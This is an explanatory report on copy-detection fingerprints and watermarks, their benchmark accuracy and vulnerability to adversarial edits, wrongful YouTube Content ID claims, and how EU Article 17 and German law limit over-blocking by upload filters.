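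Matching a near-copy is correct if the service needs to know whether two pictures show the same artwork, but it may be an error if the service needs to know which of two files a seller published. A copyright platform could group near-copies that belong to the same owner, since a match with any of them leads to the right person. Grouping doesn't help when two owners have each registered films with the same stock footage.

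The matching methods rarely mistook different photographs of the same product for copies. SSCD had the highest rate, matching 0.7% of them at the threshold for one false match per hundred uploads. DINOv2 matched at most 0.3%, although the researchers had warned that a general-purpose network might confuse such photographs.

### Why a second check did not help

The researchers checked likely matches by comparing the two pictures in detail, using a standard method called geometric verification. A program finds distinctive points in each picture, such as the corner of a logo, and pairs up those that look alike. It then looks for a single change of position, size and angle that fits as many pairs as possible. If two pictures only have similar colours, few pairs should fit the same change.

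The table shows what this check did for the smaller version of DINOv2. A stricter check requires more pairs to agree.

| Fingerprint threshold | Pairs that must agree | Copies detected | False matches in 26,820 unregistered uploads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ per comparison | No check | 61.2% | 180 |
| 1% per upload | 12 | 60.4% | 104 |
| 1% per upload | 278 | 20.6% | 0 |
| 10⁻⁴ per comparison | 12 | 79.3% | 4,390 |
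| 10⁻⁴ per comparison | 266 | 26.8% | 146 |

Loosening the fingerprint threshold catches more copies but also produces more false matches, which the second check was meant to remove. With a loose check, the matcher found 79% of copies but also matched 16% of the unregistered uploads to something they did not copy. A check strict enough to return false matches to their old level cut detection to 27%.

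This is because many of the remaining false matches were near-copies. If two phone cases carry the same drawing, the points in the two drawings line up perfectly. An altered copy may have fewer points that line up with the original, because cropping has removed some and blurring has hidden others. Requiring more points to line up can therefore reject the real copy and keep the false match.

The loose check in the second row removed 42% of the false matches and lowered detection by less than one percentage point, but a slightly stricter fingerprint threshold might have done about as well. If detection falls steadily between false-match rates of 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁸, a threshold strict enough to remove 42% of the false matches would lower detection by about one percentage point. It also wouldn't require storing the originals or comparing them in detail.

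### Evasion and forged matches

The researchers then attacked the image fingerprints on 100 registered photographs, changing each pixel by at most a few of the 256 grey levels.

In white-box attacks, a change of at most two levels let every photograph evade DINOv2, SSCD and the 2021 winner. PDQ was more resistant, missing 22% of photographs at two levels, 56% at four and 97% at eight. Changes calculated against DINOv2, SSCD and a third network did not transfer to PDQ at all, and they let only 10% of photographs evade the 2021 winner.

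An attacker can also forge a match by altering an unrelated picture until it matches a chosen one in the library. In a provenance service, this could give a fake photograph the credentials of a real one. The researchers counted a forgery as successful only if the chosen picture was the best match in the whole library and the match passed a threshold set at a false-match rate of 10⁻⁶ per comparison.

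| Image fingerprint | Largest change, in grey levels | Successful forgeries |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 contest winner | 4 | 87% |
| SSCD | 4 | 60% |
| 2021 contest winner | 8 | 100% |
| SSCD | 8 | 97% |
| DINOv2, smaller version | 8 | 36% |
| PDQ | 16 | 6% |

The two best copy detectors were the easiest to forge. Kazempourradi and colleagues attribute this to how smoothly the detectors' scores respond to changes in the pixels. A good copy detector has to give nearly the same result after a small edit, but an attacker who can compute gradients can use that smoothness to move the score steadily towards a target. PDQ turns each coefficient into a 0 or a 1, which gives the attacker less guidance.

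This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it separately. Smoothness alone can't explain all the results, since the attack evaded DINOv2 as easily as SSCD but forged far fewer matches with it. To evade a match, the attack can move a picture away from its original in any direction, but to forge one, it has to move the picture close to one particular point.

Fingerprints can also reveal something about the pictures they came from. The researchers trained a network to rebuild thumbnails from DINOv2 fingerprints, and the thumbnails showed the colours, layout and kind of object. Searching with a rebuilt thumbnail found the right picture among 5,000 in 1.7% of cases, compared with 0.02% by chance. For PDQ fingerprints, the figure was 0.2%. Because anyone can read provenance records, the researchers recommend keeping raw descriptors on the service's own computers.

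### DINOHash's short code

DINOHash detected 23.7% of altered pictures, the lowest figure in the table of image fingerprints. Sun and colleagues found that it detected 99.5% of copies after ordinary edits, but their edits were milder, and their threshold did not have to keep false matches rare across billions of comparisons.

In *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images*, Singhi, Yadav and colleagues (2025) compute the hash from the 768 numbers DINOv2 uses to describe a picture. Their program reduces these to 96 and keeps only the sign of each, which gives 96 bits.

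A code this short leaves little room for altered copies. Suppose each bit of an unrelated picture's hash independently has a 50% chance of matching the reference. To keep false matches below 10⁻⁷ per comparison, a matcher can accept at most 22 differing bits (23%) with a 96-bit hash, or 86 (34%) with a 256-bit hash. An edit that changes 30% of the bits in either hash would therefore prevent a match with the shorter one but not the longer one.

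A short hash also offers few thresholds. At the target of one false match per hundred uploads, DINOHash's threshold produced only 0.2 per hundred on the held-out pictures, because the next looser setting would have exceeded the target. DINOv2's threshold produced 1.2. DINOHash missed some copies because it met a stricter standard than DINOv2.

Kazempourradi and colleagues also made their own 256-bit hash from the smaller DINOv2, and it detected 51.9% of copies. This suggests that hash length matters a great deal, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length, because DINOHash had also had extra training against attacks.

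Singhi and colleagues first trained the network to give an attacked picture the same hash as the original. The network learned to give every picture the same hash, which met that goal but made the hash useless. They fixed this by training it to reproduce the hash that the untrained version had given the original, since those hashes differed from picture to picture.

The team reported that the hash resisted attacks much better than its rivals, scoring 62.0% when each pixel could change by four grey levels and 64.8% when it could change by eight. The second score should not be higher, because an attacker allowed eight levels can always use a change of four. The attack probably missed the most damaging changes. DualShield, the defence by Sun and colleagues, reduced the success rate of their own larger attacks from 100% to 14.0% for DINOHash and to 3.3% for SSCD.

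The two teams also assessed false matches differently. Singhi and colleagues considered the false-match rate too small to measure, so they calculated it from the coin-toss formula. The formula ignores near-copies, so the rate on a real collection is probably higher.

### Watermarks as a complement

A watermark is a signal that a program hides in a picture or recording before publication. The Content Authenticity Initiative's documentation for TrustMark, an image watermark, explains that a watermark can carry a key to the lost provenance record. The matcher reads the key directly, without having to measure how similar two works are.

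Kazempourradi and colleagues added watermarks to the registered items and repeated the alterations. The table shows how many altered copies each method could link to the original.

| | Watermark alone | Fingerprint alone | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images: TrustMark and smaller DINOv2 | 62% | 61% | 69% |
| Audio: AudioSeal and Chromaprint | 24% | 67% | 71% |
| Video: Video Seal and ISCC, 64 bits | 92% | 62% | 92% |

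For images, the watermark and the fingerprint together found 69% of copies. They would have found about 85% if their failures were independent, but large crops, screenshots and strong rotations defeated both. Each still caught some copies the other missed, because the watermark survived noise and captions better and the fingerprint survived a slight rotation or an added margin. In music, neither survived changes of pitch, tempo or speed.

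The video result, which looks best, comes from an easier test than a platform would face. The researchers checked whether the hidden bits agreed closely enough with the key they expected. A platform that receives an unknown upload has no expected key, so it would have to compare the bits with every key in its library.

Watermarks can also produce false matches. TrustMark's decoder corrects errors by accepting any set of bits close enough to a valid key, and random bits are sometimes close enough. Across TrustMark's four versions, the decoder returned a key for 6% to 15% of unmarked images when the researchers tried each image in four forms. None of those results passed when the researchers compared the bits with the expected key.

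AudioSeal's 16-bit key has only 65,536 possible values, so a library with more recordings than that can't give each one a unique key. In the test, two of the 200 recordings shared a key.

Adding a watermark also changes the fingerprint. After watermarking, 62% of images no longer matched their originals under the ISCC code, compared with 0.3% under PDQ. The watermark probably changed what the ISCC code trims from white backgrounds. A service that uses both watermarks and fingerprints should therefore register the fingerprint of the watermarked version.

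Watermarks, like DualShield's altered references, mainly suit new works whose owners control every copy from the start. The benchmark tested watermarks only against routine processing. Singhi and colleagues warn that anyone who obtains a leaked watermarking model may be able to remove or fake the marks.

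## Wrongful Content ID claims in 2025 and 2026

A Content ID claim on YouTube can be wrong in four ways. False matches like those in the October 2026 benchmark are one of the four, and they don't necessarily cause most wrongful claims.

In a false match, the upload doesn't contain the registered recording at all. The other three causes all start from a correct match.

Some wrongful claims come from wrong or expired rights data. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024* includes YouTube's example of a news channel that registered public-domain NASA footage of a Mars rover. Content ID then made claims against everybody else who had used the footage, including NASA. According to YouTube, one bad reference can affect "hundreds or even thousands of videos". Techdirt's *YouTube Copyright Filters Suck* (2019) reports that hundreds of people who had posted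 videos of the game Beat Saber received claims that year connected with "The Tonight Show", although neither the game's developers nor the broadcaster, NBC, wanted the videos taken down. NBC had most likely made a similar mistake by registering a whole episode in which the programme showed the game.

A fraudulent claim can work the same way, except that the claimant knows the recording belongs to someone else. The matcher can't detect intent, and outsiders often can't tell fraud from carelessness.

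The remaining cause of wrongful claims is a correct match to a lawful use, such as a review that plays part of a song. Filters such as Content ID are supposed to allow for copyright exceptions but often fail to, according to *Great Disappearance Acts Generative Search and Shadow Banning* (2026).

### Google's figures for 2025

Content ID processed 2,502,941,368 claims in 2025, 14% more than the year before. Uploaders disputed 12,840,608 of them, or 0.51%, and won 67.42% of those disputes, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*.

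Software made about 99.7% of Content ID claims in 2024, and rights holders made the other 0.31% by hand. The split was probably similar in 2025. The 99.48% figure in reports on 2025 is Content ID's share of all copyright actions on YouTube, which includes both automated and manual Content ID claims.

Uploaders win a dispute when the claimant either releases the claim or doesn't reply in time, according to Google's *Highlights from the YouTube Copyright Transparency Report*, which covers the second half of 2023. A win therefore doesn't mean that anybody judged the claim to be wrong. In 2025, uploaders who lost the first round and appealed won 75% of their appeals. Only 10,698 claims reached the last stage, where the rights holder has to sue or let the video stand. Fewer than 1% of those led to a lawsuit, so at most 106 of the year's 2.5 billion claims went to court.

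Multiplying the two percentages gives about 0.35% of all claims, or 8.7 million, that ended in the uploader's favour after the first round. This is not a false-match rate either, because it combines all four causes. A reviewer who wins on fair use counts the same as a musician whose song Content ID misidentified. The figure also includes valid claims that the owner didn't defend, and leaves out wrongful ones that nobody disputed.

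Google's percentages also have a different denominator, because they are shares of claims, not of comparisons or uploads. At 20 million uploads a day, YouTube received about 7.3 billion videos in 2025. If all 8.7 million successful disputes had concerned false matches, and there had been no other false matches, the rate would have been one for every 840 uploads, or 0.12%.

The estimated number of wrongful claims depends heavily on how many of them uploaders dispute. The table is based on the assumption that every dispute was resolved correctly.

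| Share of wrongful claims that uploaders successfully dispute | Wrongful claims in 2025 | Share of all claims |
|---|---|---|
| All | 8.7 million | 0.35% |
| One in ten | 87 million | 3.5% |
| One in a hundred | 870 million | 35% |

Google's figures are compatible with every row.

### Why so few people dispute

YouTube's first transparency report covered the first half of 2021, when uploaders disputed fewer than 1% of 772 million claims and won 60% of those disputes. YouTube took the low dispute rate as evidence that errors were rare, and concluded that its process "provides real recourse" when they occur.

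*YouTube's first copyright transparency report 2021 a step towards factfulness* (Kluwer Copyright Blog, 2022) largely agreed. It put the dispute rate at 0.5% and stressed that YouTube gives Content ID only to rights holders who know copyright and can manage a complicated tool. A month earlier, on the same blog, Paul Keller of the Institute for Information Law had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same report in *Overblocking is real*. The two readings are closer than they look. If 0.5% of 772 million claims were disputed and 60% of those disputes succeeded, there were about 2.3 million successful disputes in six months, which is a large number even though it is a tiny share of all claims.

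The EFF objected that YouTube could not infer accuracy from the number of disputes, because creators are afraid to dispute claims. If an uploader contests a Content ID claim, the claimant can respond with a formal removal request, which can put a copyright strike on the channel. An uploader who collects enough strikes can lose the account. One music reviewer told the EFF that fighting claims would take months, so the reviewer accepts every one and gives up most or all of the direct income from the videos.

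The EFF's evidence comes from individual creators, so it can't show how widespread this fear is. Public complaints have the same limitation. *Copyright callouts and the promise of creator-driven platform governance* (Hallinan, Reynolds and Rothenstein, 2024) examines 135 videos by creators about claims they considered false, but creators who make such videos are presumably more willing than most to fight. Still, the objection doesn't depend on every creator being afraid. If uploaders successfully dispute only one wrongful claim in ten, the true number of wrongful claims is ten times the number of successful disputes.

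Uploaders also have more mundane reasons not to dispute a claim. Rights holders chose to monetise more than 90% of claims in 2025, and an uploader whose video earns nothing loses little when the rights holder takes the advertising revenue. Rijo (2026), in *YouTube gives creators 4 AI tracks to clear music copyright claims*, reported that since November 2026 uploaders outside the European Economic Area have also been able to clear a claim by replacing the song with an AI-generated instrumental. Wrongful claims cleared this way do not appear in the dispute figures.

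In 2024 uploaders disputed 1.13% of manual claims but only 0.54% of automated ones. This suggests that false matches by Content ID don't cause most disputes. If they did, we would expect uploaders to dispute automated claims more often, since somebody who makes a claim by hand has presumably watched or listened to the video. The evidence is modest because manual claims include those on brief excerpts that Content ID missed, which are more likely to be fair use.

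### An audit that did not depend on disputes

Arnórsson, Bechtold and Peukert, later joined by Tucker, uploaded their own videos in private mode for an audit. They knew in advance which videos warranted a claim, so the audit avoids the problem of undisputed claims.

In the abstract of a 2025 conference talk, Bechtold and colleagues report that Content ID flagged 45% of the videos it should have left alone and missed 45% of the videos it should have flagged.

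The 45% is the share of uploads deserving no claim that received one anyway, not the share of Content ID's claims that are wrongful. The second share also depends on how many uploads contain music that somebody can rightfully claim. The table applies the audit's two rates to 10,000 hypothetical uploads.

| Uploads that deserve a claim | Rightful claims | Wrongful claims | Wrongful share of claims |
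|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2,750 | 2,250 | 45% |
| 9,000 | 4,950 | 450 | 8% |
| 9,900 | 5,445 | 45 | 0.8% |

The audit's results are consistent with only a small share of claims being wrongful if nearly everyone who uploads music uses protected songs. But a musician who uploads only music that nobody owns would have almost an even chance of receiving a claim. Both rates depend on which works the researchers chose, so the rates for ordinary uploads may be higher or lower.

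Bechtold and colleagues attribute the excessive claims to copyright trolls, people who claim works they have no right to. Enforcement can be wrong even when matching is accurate. If a troll registers an old recording whose copyright has expired, the matcher correctly recognises uploads of that recording, but the resulting claims are wrongful. If a small label has no access to Content ID and never registers its new single, pirated copies stay up because the matcher has nothing to compare them with.

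The second 45% is therefore not the rate of missed copies that a fingerprint benchmark would measure. Lowering the match threshold can't find a song that is missing from the library. The researchers found that major labels used Content ID more effectively than independent ones, and they think the main reason is YouTube's rules on who gets access.

Only 4,454 rights holders actively used Content ID in 2025, but a troll can reach it the way many musicians do, through a distributor that has access. This weakens YouTube's defense of restricted access as a way to keep bad references out, though YouTube is right that a bad reference can do a lot of damage.

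### Registering someone else's recording first

Murphy Campbell, a folk singer from North Carolina, lost part of her advertising income to wrongful Content ID claims in 2026. On 25 March, someone using the name "Murphy Rider" uploaded several videos through a distributor called Vydia. The videos were never public, but "Rider" used them to make claims on Campbell's own videos, according to Music Business Worldwide's *A folk musician had her voice cloned by AI* (2026). YouTube told Campbell that she was now sharing the revenue from her performance of "Darling Corey" with the music's copyright owners.

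The songs are in the public domain, but Campbell owns her recordings of them. Vydia released the claims and banned the user. Its founder, Roy LaManna, suggested that someone had noticed Campbell's recordings were missing from the fingerprint databases and registered them before she did. If he is right, the matches were correct, and a stricter threshold would not have prevented the claims.

AI-generated covers of Campbell's songs had also appeared on Spotify in January, which raised the question of whether one of them had served as the reference. LaManna said this was impossible because a claim requires "an exact match". That overstates the requirement, since Google says that Content ID has to recognise pitch-shifted and otherwise altered copies. But his conclusion is plausible, because an AI cover is a new recording, and a fingerprint designed to recognise particular recordings should normally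 distinguish it from the original.

LaManna also said that only 0.02% of Vydia's more than six million Content ID claims, or about 1,200, had turned out to be invalid. Like Google's figure, this one includes only the wrongful claims that somebody noticed and objected to.

### The removal of Samantha Shokin's video

In October 2026 the musician Samantha Shokin found that YouTube had taken down her recording of "Bre Petrunko", a Bulgarian folk song in the public domain. Gault (2026) reported in *How an AI Content Mill Put a Real Musician Through Copyright Hell* that a company called Media Nov Records claimed to own it. Media Nov runs about 500 YouTube channels. Gault's publication, 404 Media, examined some of them and found them full of repetitive electronic music and AI-generated pictures.

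Media Nov filed a removal request, a formal legal notice that asks YouTube to take a video down, rather than a Content ID claim. Gault nevertheless describes the case as an abuse of YouTube's automated copyright detectors. Shokin's channel received a copyright strike, whereas Content ID claims usually don't affect a channel, according to Google's *Learn about Content ID claims*. A removal request doesn't require a match in Content ID's reference library, so the case isn't evidence that Content ID's matching is too tolerant.

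Another matcher may have been involved, because Media Nov advertises its own "AI-powered content recognition" along with automated takedown requests. TechSpot's *AI music company claims copyright over musician's own recording* (2026) reports that Media Nov did not answer when 404 Media asked which work in its catalogue had led to the complaint. Several causes therefore remain possible.

One possible explanation involves a sample pack, a collection of short recordings that producers buy to use in their own tracks. The company Loopmasters had included Shokin's recording in such a pack without realising that she hadn't agreed to it. Dozens of electronic tracks used her voice, and one of them had more than four million views. If Media Nov handled the rights to one of these tracks, its software could have correctly found the same voice in Shokin's video, leading to the wrong conclusion that she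 had copied the track when it had used her recording.

Media Nov mentioned Philip Koutev, a Bulgarian composer who popularised an arrangement of the song in 1963, and said it held certain rights in the "relevant musical content". Rights in an arrangement are separate from rights in a recording, so they wouldn't have given Media Nov ownership of Shokin's recording. The claim could also have been fraud. We can't tell which it was without knowing which work Media Nov had in mind.

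American law lets an uploader answer a removal request with a counter-notification, and the video goes back up unless the claimant shows within ten business days that it has gone to court. Shokin filed two counter-notifications and YouTube rejected both, so the ten days never began, as Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026) points out. YouTube wrote that it was unclear whether she had a valid reason and told her to contact the copyright holder. That meant Media Nov, which hadn't answered her emails and later blamed its spam folder.

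After 404 Media got in touch, Media Nov asked Shokin for proof of ownership and withdrew the request minutes later, saying the video had "not generated revenue or received views". The video had about 125,000 views. YouTube restored it roughly a day later, though Media Nov said it was not giving up any rights and intended to take legal action.

A proper check at either company could have prevented most of this. Alfred Steiner, a copyright lawyer, told 404 Media that many platforms restore a video when the uploader asserts a right to it, because doing so carries no risk for them. YouTube has good reason to be suspicious of removal requests. Its reviewers judged more than 6% of those sent through its public web form in 2025 to be likely false ownership claims, more than ten times the rate for its other removal tools. Uploaders contested 9.9% of web-form removals, about 19 times the share of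 Content ID claims they disputed. Abuse probably explains part of the difference, but uploaders also have more reason to object when they lose the whole video.

### Two performances of the same piece

Possible false matches are clearer in classical music, because many people record the same pieces and nobody owns the older compositions. In 2018, the pianist James Rhodes posted a Facebook video of himself playing Bach and received a copyright claim, according to Above the Law. His new performance could not have been a copy of someone else's recording, so a false match is the most likely explanation. This case is not direct evidence about Content ID, because it happened on Facebook, but performers have made similar complaints about YouTube, for example in *Dear Google*.

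The claims against Ulrich Kaiser, a German music professor, are harder to classify. Kaiser posted a video with old recordings playing in the background and received a Content ID claim in less than three minutes. The claim was for a performance of a piece by the 17th-century composer Biber. That performance was first published in 1962 and is out of copyright in Germany. YouTube quickly restored the video when he objected. Kaiser then opened a test account, uploaded more recordings, and soon received claims on music by Bartók, Schubert, Puccini and Wagner, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube’s Content-ID Flags Music Prof’s Public Domain Beethoven and Wagner Uploads*.

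A record label might have reissued the same performances and registered them, in which case the matches were correct but the rights had expired in Germany. Or Content ID might have confused Kaiser's recordings with other performances of the same pieces. Only comparing the recordings with the references would show which happened. Expired rights seem to me a more likely explanation for the Biber claim than a false match, since few people would confuse a 1962 recording with a modern one, though a fingerprint might. The audit also found that Content ID doesn't account for regional differences in copyright, which would produce claims on recordings whose rights have expired in Germany but not elsewhere.

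A matcher that tolerates tempo changes is more likely to confuse two performances. Suppose one pianist plays three notes with gaps of 0.50 and 0.25 seconds, and another plays the same notes 8% more slowly, with gaps of 0.54 and 0.27 seconds. Shazam's method stores the gaps, so it can distinguish the two performances. Panako stores the ratio between the gaps, which is 2 for both pianists, so the three notes could give the same hash if the pianos are tuned alike.

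Real performances are less regular than this. Pianists vary their tempo within a phrase, and two pianos in two rooms produce different spectra, so most hashes would still differ. But a difference in tempo no longer helps to tell two performances apart. Measuring how much this matters would require a library with many performances of the same pieces. Similarly, the near-duplicate photographs in the October 2026 benchmark exposed errors that unrelated pictures would not have.

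Recordings of rain, wind or steady noise could also lead to wrongful claims. They have few distinctive peaks, so a fingerprint that discards fine detail may keep too little to tell them apart.

### What a more sensitive matcher would add

More tolerant matching could also lead to more wrongful claims based on correct matches. A matcher that tolerates small speed errors in digitised old records would match more of them to reissues whose copyright has expired. A fraudulent reference would match altered copies of the stolen recording as well as exact ones. If the matcher were tolerant enough to treat an AI imitation as a copy, a fraudster could register the imitation and claim the original.

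If the matcher became better at finding the short excerpts that rights holders now claim by hand, it would claim them automatically, without anyone needing to watch the video first, and this would harm lawful uses.

Lowering the match threshold could increase false matches much faster than wrongful claims based on correct matches. Suppose a platform makes 1,000 wrongful claims a week, 50 from false matches and 950 from correct ones. Under the invented bell curves used earlier, lowering the threshold from 50 to 45 multiplies false matches by 290, so the 50 become 14,500. It also raises the share of altered copies detected from 84% to 93%, so the other 950 claims would rise to only about 1,050 even if they all involved altered copies. False matches would then make up 93% of wrongful claims, up from 5%.

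The share of false matches may be low today because the threshold is strict, so a low share doesn't show that a platform can safely loosen it. If the platform instead added tolerance by testing 22 versions of each upload, with a stricter threshold of 54.1 for the 21 extra versions, the 50 false matches would rise to at most 55.

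## The European Union's limit on over-blocking

In the European Union, a platform can break copyright law either by letting a copy through or by blocking a lawful upload. Both rules come from Article 17 of the 2019 Copyright Directive, which covers commercial services, such as YouTube, that store and promote large amounts of copyrighted material uploaded by their users.

Under Article 17, a platform is directly liable for its users' infringing uploads unless the rights holders have given it permission. Without permission, it can avoid liability only by proving that it made "best efforts" to get a licence and to block any works that rights holders had identified to it. It must also have removed works quickly after a proper notice and tried to stop people from uploading them again.

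Under paragraph 7 of the same article, cooperation between platforms and rights holders must not keep lawful uploads off the service. Every member state must let users quote, criticise and review works, and use them for caricature, parody or pastiche.

The duty to make best efforts encourages platforms to match more tolerantly. Courts judge those efforts by high industry standards, which change as technology improves. If other platforms can recognise mirrored films, a platform that can't may have trouble showing that it made best efforts. A platform can catch more altered copies by lowering its match threshold, but the extra false matches may block lawful uploads, which paragraph 7 forbids.

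A service's duties also depend on its size and the cost of the tools. Services less than three years old with a turnover below €10 million have lighter duties.

### Poland's challenge

Poland asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), to strike down the duty to keep works off a service, or all of Article 17 if that duty could not be separated from the rest. It argued that platforms would have to check every upload before publication and that only automatic filters could do this. It said these filters would block some lawful uploads before anyone had seen them. An uploader could complain, but by the time the platform restored a video, people might have lost interest in it.

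The EU's institutions replied that the directive doesn't mention filters and that platforms could choose other methods. In *Opinion of Advocate General Saugmandsgaard Øe* (2021), the advocate general was not persuaded. He cited an estimate that YouTube would need about 70,000 full-time employees to check the 432,000 hours of video it received each day. An advocate general advises the Court before it rules, but the judges are free to disagree.

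Spain and France thought a platform could block everything that matched and restore lawful uploads after complaints. Saugmandsgaard Øe rejected this reading because many users would not know whether they had grounds to complain. According to Google, uploaders dispute about one Content ID claim in 200, which is consistent with his concern. In his view, platforms have to protect lawful uses when they filter, and the complaint procedure corrects the remaining mistakes.

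### Mirrored films and false positives

Saugmandsgaard Øe concluded that platforms should automatically block only uploads that are "identical" or "equivalent" to a registered work. An equivalent upload differs so little from the original that the public would not distinguish the two. His examples include reversing the image or changing the speed to get past a filter.

A mirrored film fits this definition well. A song played 20% faster is a harder case, because listeners notice the change.

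He was also fairly optimistic about the technology, and wrote that fingerprinting can recognise reversed and sped-up films, citing a French report from 2020. Some systems can, but several widely available fingerprints failed on flips or large crops in the October 2026 benchmark. He accepted that people would get around some filters, but did not think this made the duty to filter inappropriate.

Deciding whether an extract reused in another context is lawful takes judgement. Saugmandsgaard Øe wrote that platforms should presume such uploads lawful whenever an exception might reasonably apply. He warned that the risk of over-blocking grows as matchers become able to recognise shorter extracts. He also gave the example of a record producer who registers a recording of a Chopin nocturne with Content ID. Because the system can recognise melodies as well as recordings, it might block videos of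 amateurs playing the same piece.

In these ambiguous cases, he thought the EU's lawmakers were right to treat false positives as more serious than false negatives. By a false positive he meant the blocking of any lawful upload. This is broader than a false match, since it includes blocking a parody that the matcher correctly recognised as containing a film.

He thought a negligible number of false positives was acceptable, but that the rate should be as low as possible. If the available technology produced a significant rate of false positives for some kind of work, he thought platforms should not filter that kind automatically.

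### What the Court decided and what it left open

The Court dismissed Poland's case on 26 April 2022, in *Poland v European Parliament and Council* (2022). But it agreed with Poland that platforms have to check uploads in advance, that many can do so only with automatic filters, and that this restricts freedom of expression. At the hearing, none of the institutions or governments defending the article could name an alternative to filters.

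But the judges held that Article 17 contains enough safeguards to justify the restriction. Platforms only have to make their best efforts to stop infringing uploads, but they must ensure that lawful ones aren't blocked. They also can't be required to block an upload if they would have to independently assess whether it was lawful.

The CJEU repeated a principle from a 2012 case about a social network. A filter is incompatible with freedom of expression if it "might not distinguish adequately between unlawful content and lawful content" and so could block lawful communications.

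The judgment doesn't define "adequately" or set a numerical error rate. The judges probably meant to allow filters that sometimes block lawful uploads, since they described the complaint procedure as a safeguard for such mistakes. Read strictly, though, the principle would rule out every filter, because any real filter could block something lawful. The judges cited other parts of Saugmandsgaard Øe's opinion, but not his passages on equivalent copies, the ranking of errors or the acceptable error rate. Those passages may influence later cases, but they are not binding.

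A numerical limit would also have to specify whether it applied to the share of lawful uploads that are blocked or the share of blocks that are wrong. If a platform received a million uploads, correctly blocked 8,400 copies and wrongly blocked 100 lawful videos, it would have blocked about 0.01% of lawful uploads, but about 1.2% of its blocks would be wrong. It would therefore meet a 1% limit on the first measure but not on the second.

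The Court also expressly left open whether any country's version of the law, or any platform's filter, respects users' rights. *What happens next with upload filters in the EU*, by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, noted that the legal scholar Martin Husovec had questioned whether anyone could build the ideal filters the Court prescribed.

### Germany's rule after the match

Germany tried to answer part of that question before the judgment. Its *Act on the Copyright Liability of Online Content Sharing Service Providers* (2021) adds a legal test between matching an upload and blocking it. The rules took effect on 1 August 2021, according to the German government's *Act to adapt copyright law*. In *Germany attempts to square the circle in its implementation of Article 17*, Reda and Selinger (2021) called the law the most ambitious national version of Article 17.

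When a matcher finds part of a protected work in an upload, the platform must presume the upload lawful if it uses less than half of the work, combines the extract with other content, and is either a "minor use" or flagged by the uploader as legally permitted. The half-work limit does not apply to pictures, which an upload may use whole.

A use is minor if it makes little or no money and stays within these limits:

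| Kind of work | Limit |
|---|---|
| Film or video | 15 seconds |
| Sound recording | 15 seconds |
| Text | 160 characters |
| Picture | 125 kilobytes |

The platform publishes the upload, tells the rights holder and pays for minor uses. If the rights holder complains, the platform has a week to decide, and the upload normally stays up until then. After a person has checked the upload, a trusted rights holder can have it blocked at once by declaring that the presumption is wrong and that the upload seriously harms the work's commercial use.

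The limits determine only what a platform may do automatically. They don't create a right to use 15 seconds of any film, and a 10-second clip can still infringe copyright. Saugmandsgaard Øe made a similar point about match thresholds. Length alone can't show that a clip is a lawful quotation, but it can identify cases where quotation is plausible.

The next table applies the German conditions to a 100-minute film, assuming the matcher recognises every copied second and no upload makes money.

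| Upload | Result |
|---|---|
| The whole film, mirrored | No presumption, so the platform may block it |
| The whole film with an hour of other footage | No presumption, so the platform may block it |
| A 12-second clip in a review | Stays up as a minor use |
| A 40-second clip in a review | Stays up if the uploader flags it as permitted |
| A 12-second clip with nothing added | No presumption, so the platform may block it |

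Padding doesn't protect a copied film, because the test measures how much of the film appears in the upload. Mirroring doesn't help either once the matcher has found the copy. The rule therefore lets a platform use a more sensitive matcher without automatically blocking many of the short quotations the matcher finds.

But the rule can't help a platform find an altered copy that its fingerprint misses. It also depends on the matcher measuring the extract correctly. If a matcher mistakes a pianist's whole performance for somebody else's recording, the pianist will appear to have copied all of it, and the presumption won't prevent the block. A brief false match, such as ten seconds of similar-sounding rain in a longer video, is more likely to pass as a minor use.

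Changes of speed make the limits harder to apply. Eighteen seconds of a song last only 15 seconds when played 20% faster, and the 15-second limit could refer to either length. The 125-kilobyte limit for pictures is also odd for matching, because it concerns file size. Heavy compression can bring a complete photograph below the limit, and most fingerprints still recognise it easily.

### How sure should a platform be before it blocks?

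A simple cost calculation shows why platforms and uploaders may want different thresholds. Let p be the probability that an upload infringes copyright, given everything the platform knows about the match. Let C_FP be the cost of a wrongful block and C_FN the cost of a missed copy. Blocking the upload has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and leaving it up has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

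p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

Suppose a wrongful block costs the platform €1, mainly for handling occasional complaints, and a missed copy costs it €9 in legal claims. The platform saves money by blocking any upload whose probability of infringing, p, is above 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. It would block uploads with a 20% chance of infringing, even though four out of five of those blocks would be wrong.

Suppose each wrongful block also costs the uploader €20 in lost income and audience. A wrongful block then costs €21 in total, so blocking is worthwhile only when p is above 21/(21 + 9), or 70%. This assumes the platform's €9 is a fair measure of the harm to the rights holder.

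To convert between similarity scores and these probabilities, the platform has to know how common copies and false matches are at each score. The table shows the conversion for the invented bell curves used earlier, with a million uploads a day, 10,000 of them altered copies, and ten million references. It assumes for now that every true copy infringes and every false match blocks a lawful upload.

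| Costs included | Minimum probability | Match threshold | Copies missed a day | False matches a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform's only | 10% | 51.3 | 1,900 | 1,900 |
| Platform's and uploader's | 70% | 53.5 | 2,600 | 100 |

Raising the threshold costs about €5,900 a day in additional missed copies and saves about €38,000 in wrongful blocks. But the platform receives only about €1,800 of that saving, so it would lose money by making the change. A penalty of €20 for each wrongful block would give it a reason to choose the higher threshold. Saugmandsgaard Øe argued that national law should include effective sanctions, and that platforms should lose their exemption from liability if they disregard users' rights.

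Raising the match threshold can't separate lawful uses from infringing ones. Suppose a review is certain to contain 40 seconds of a film, and half of all such reviews are lawful quotations. Then p is only 50%, however high the match score. A platform that considers only its own losses would block the review, while one that also counts the uploader's loss would leave it up. The German presumption addresses such cases because it depends on how the upload uses the film.

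If a wrongful block is worse than a missed copy, as Saugmandsgaard Øe believed for ambiguous uploads, the formula gives a minimum probability above 50%. But a platform can't defend blocking a parody by showing that its filter minimises harm on average, because Article 17 protects each lawful upload.

### New films and live events

The minimum probability is lower when a missed copy costs more. If missing one copy of a film still in cinemas costs €189 instead of €9, and a wrongful block still costs €21, the minimum falls from 70% to 10%.

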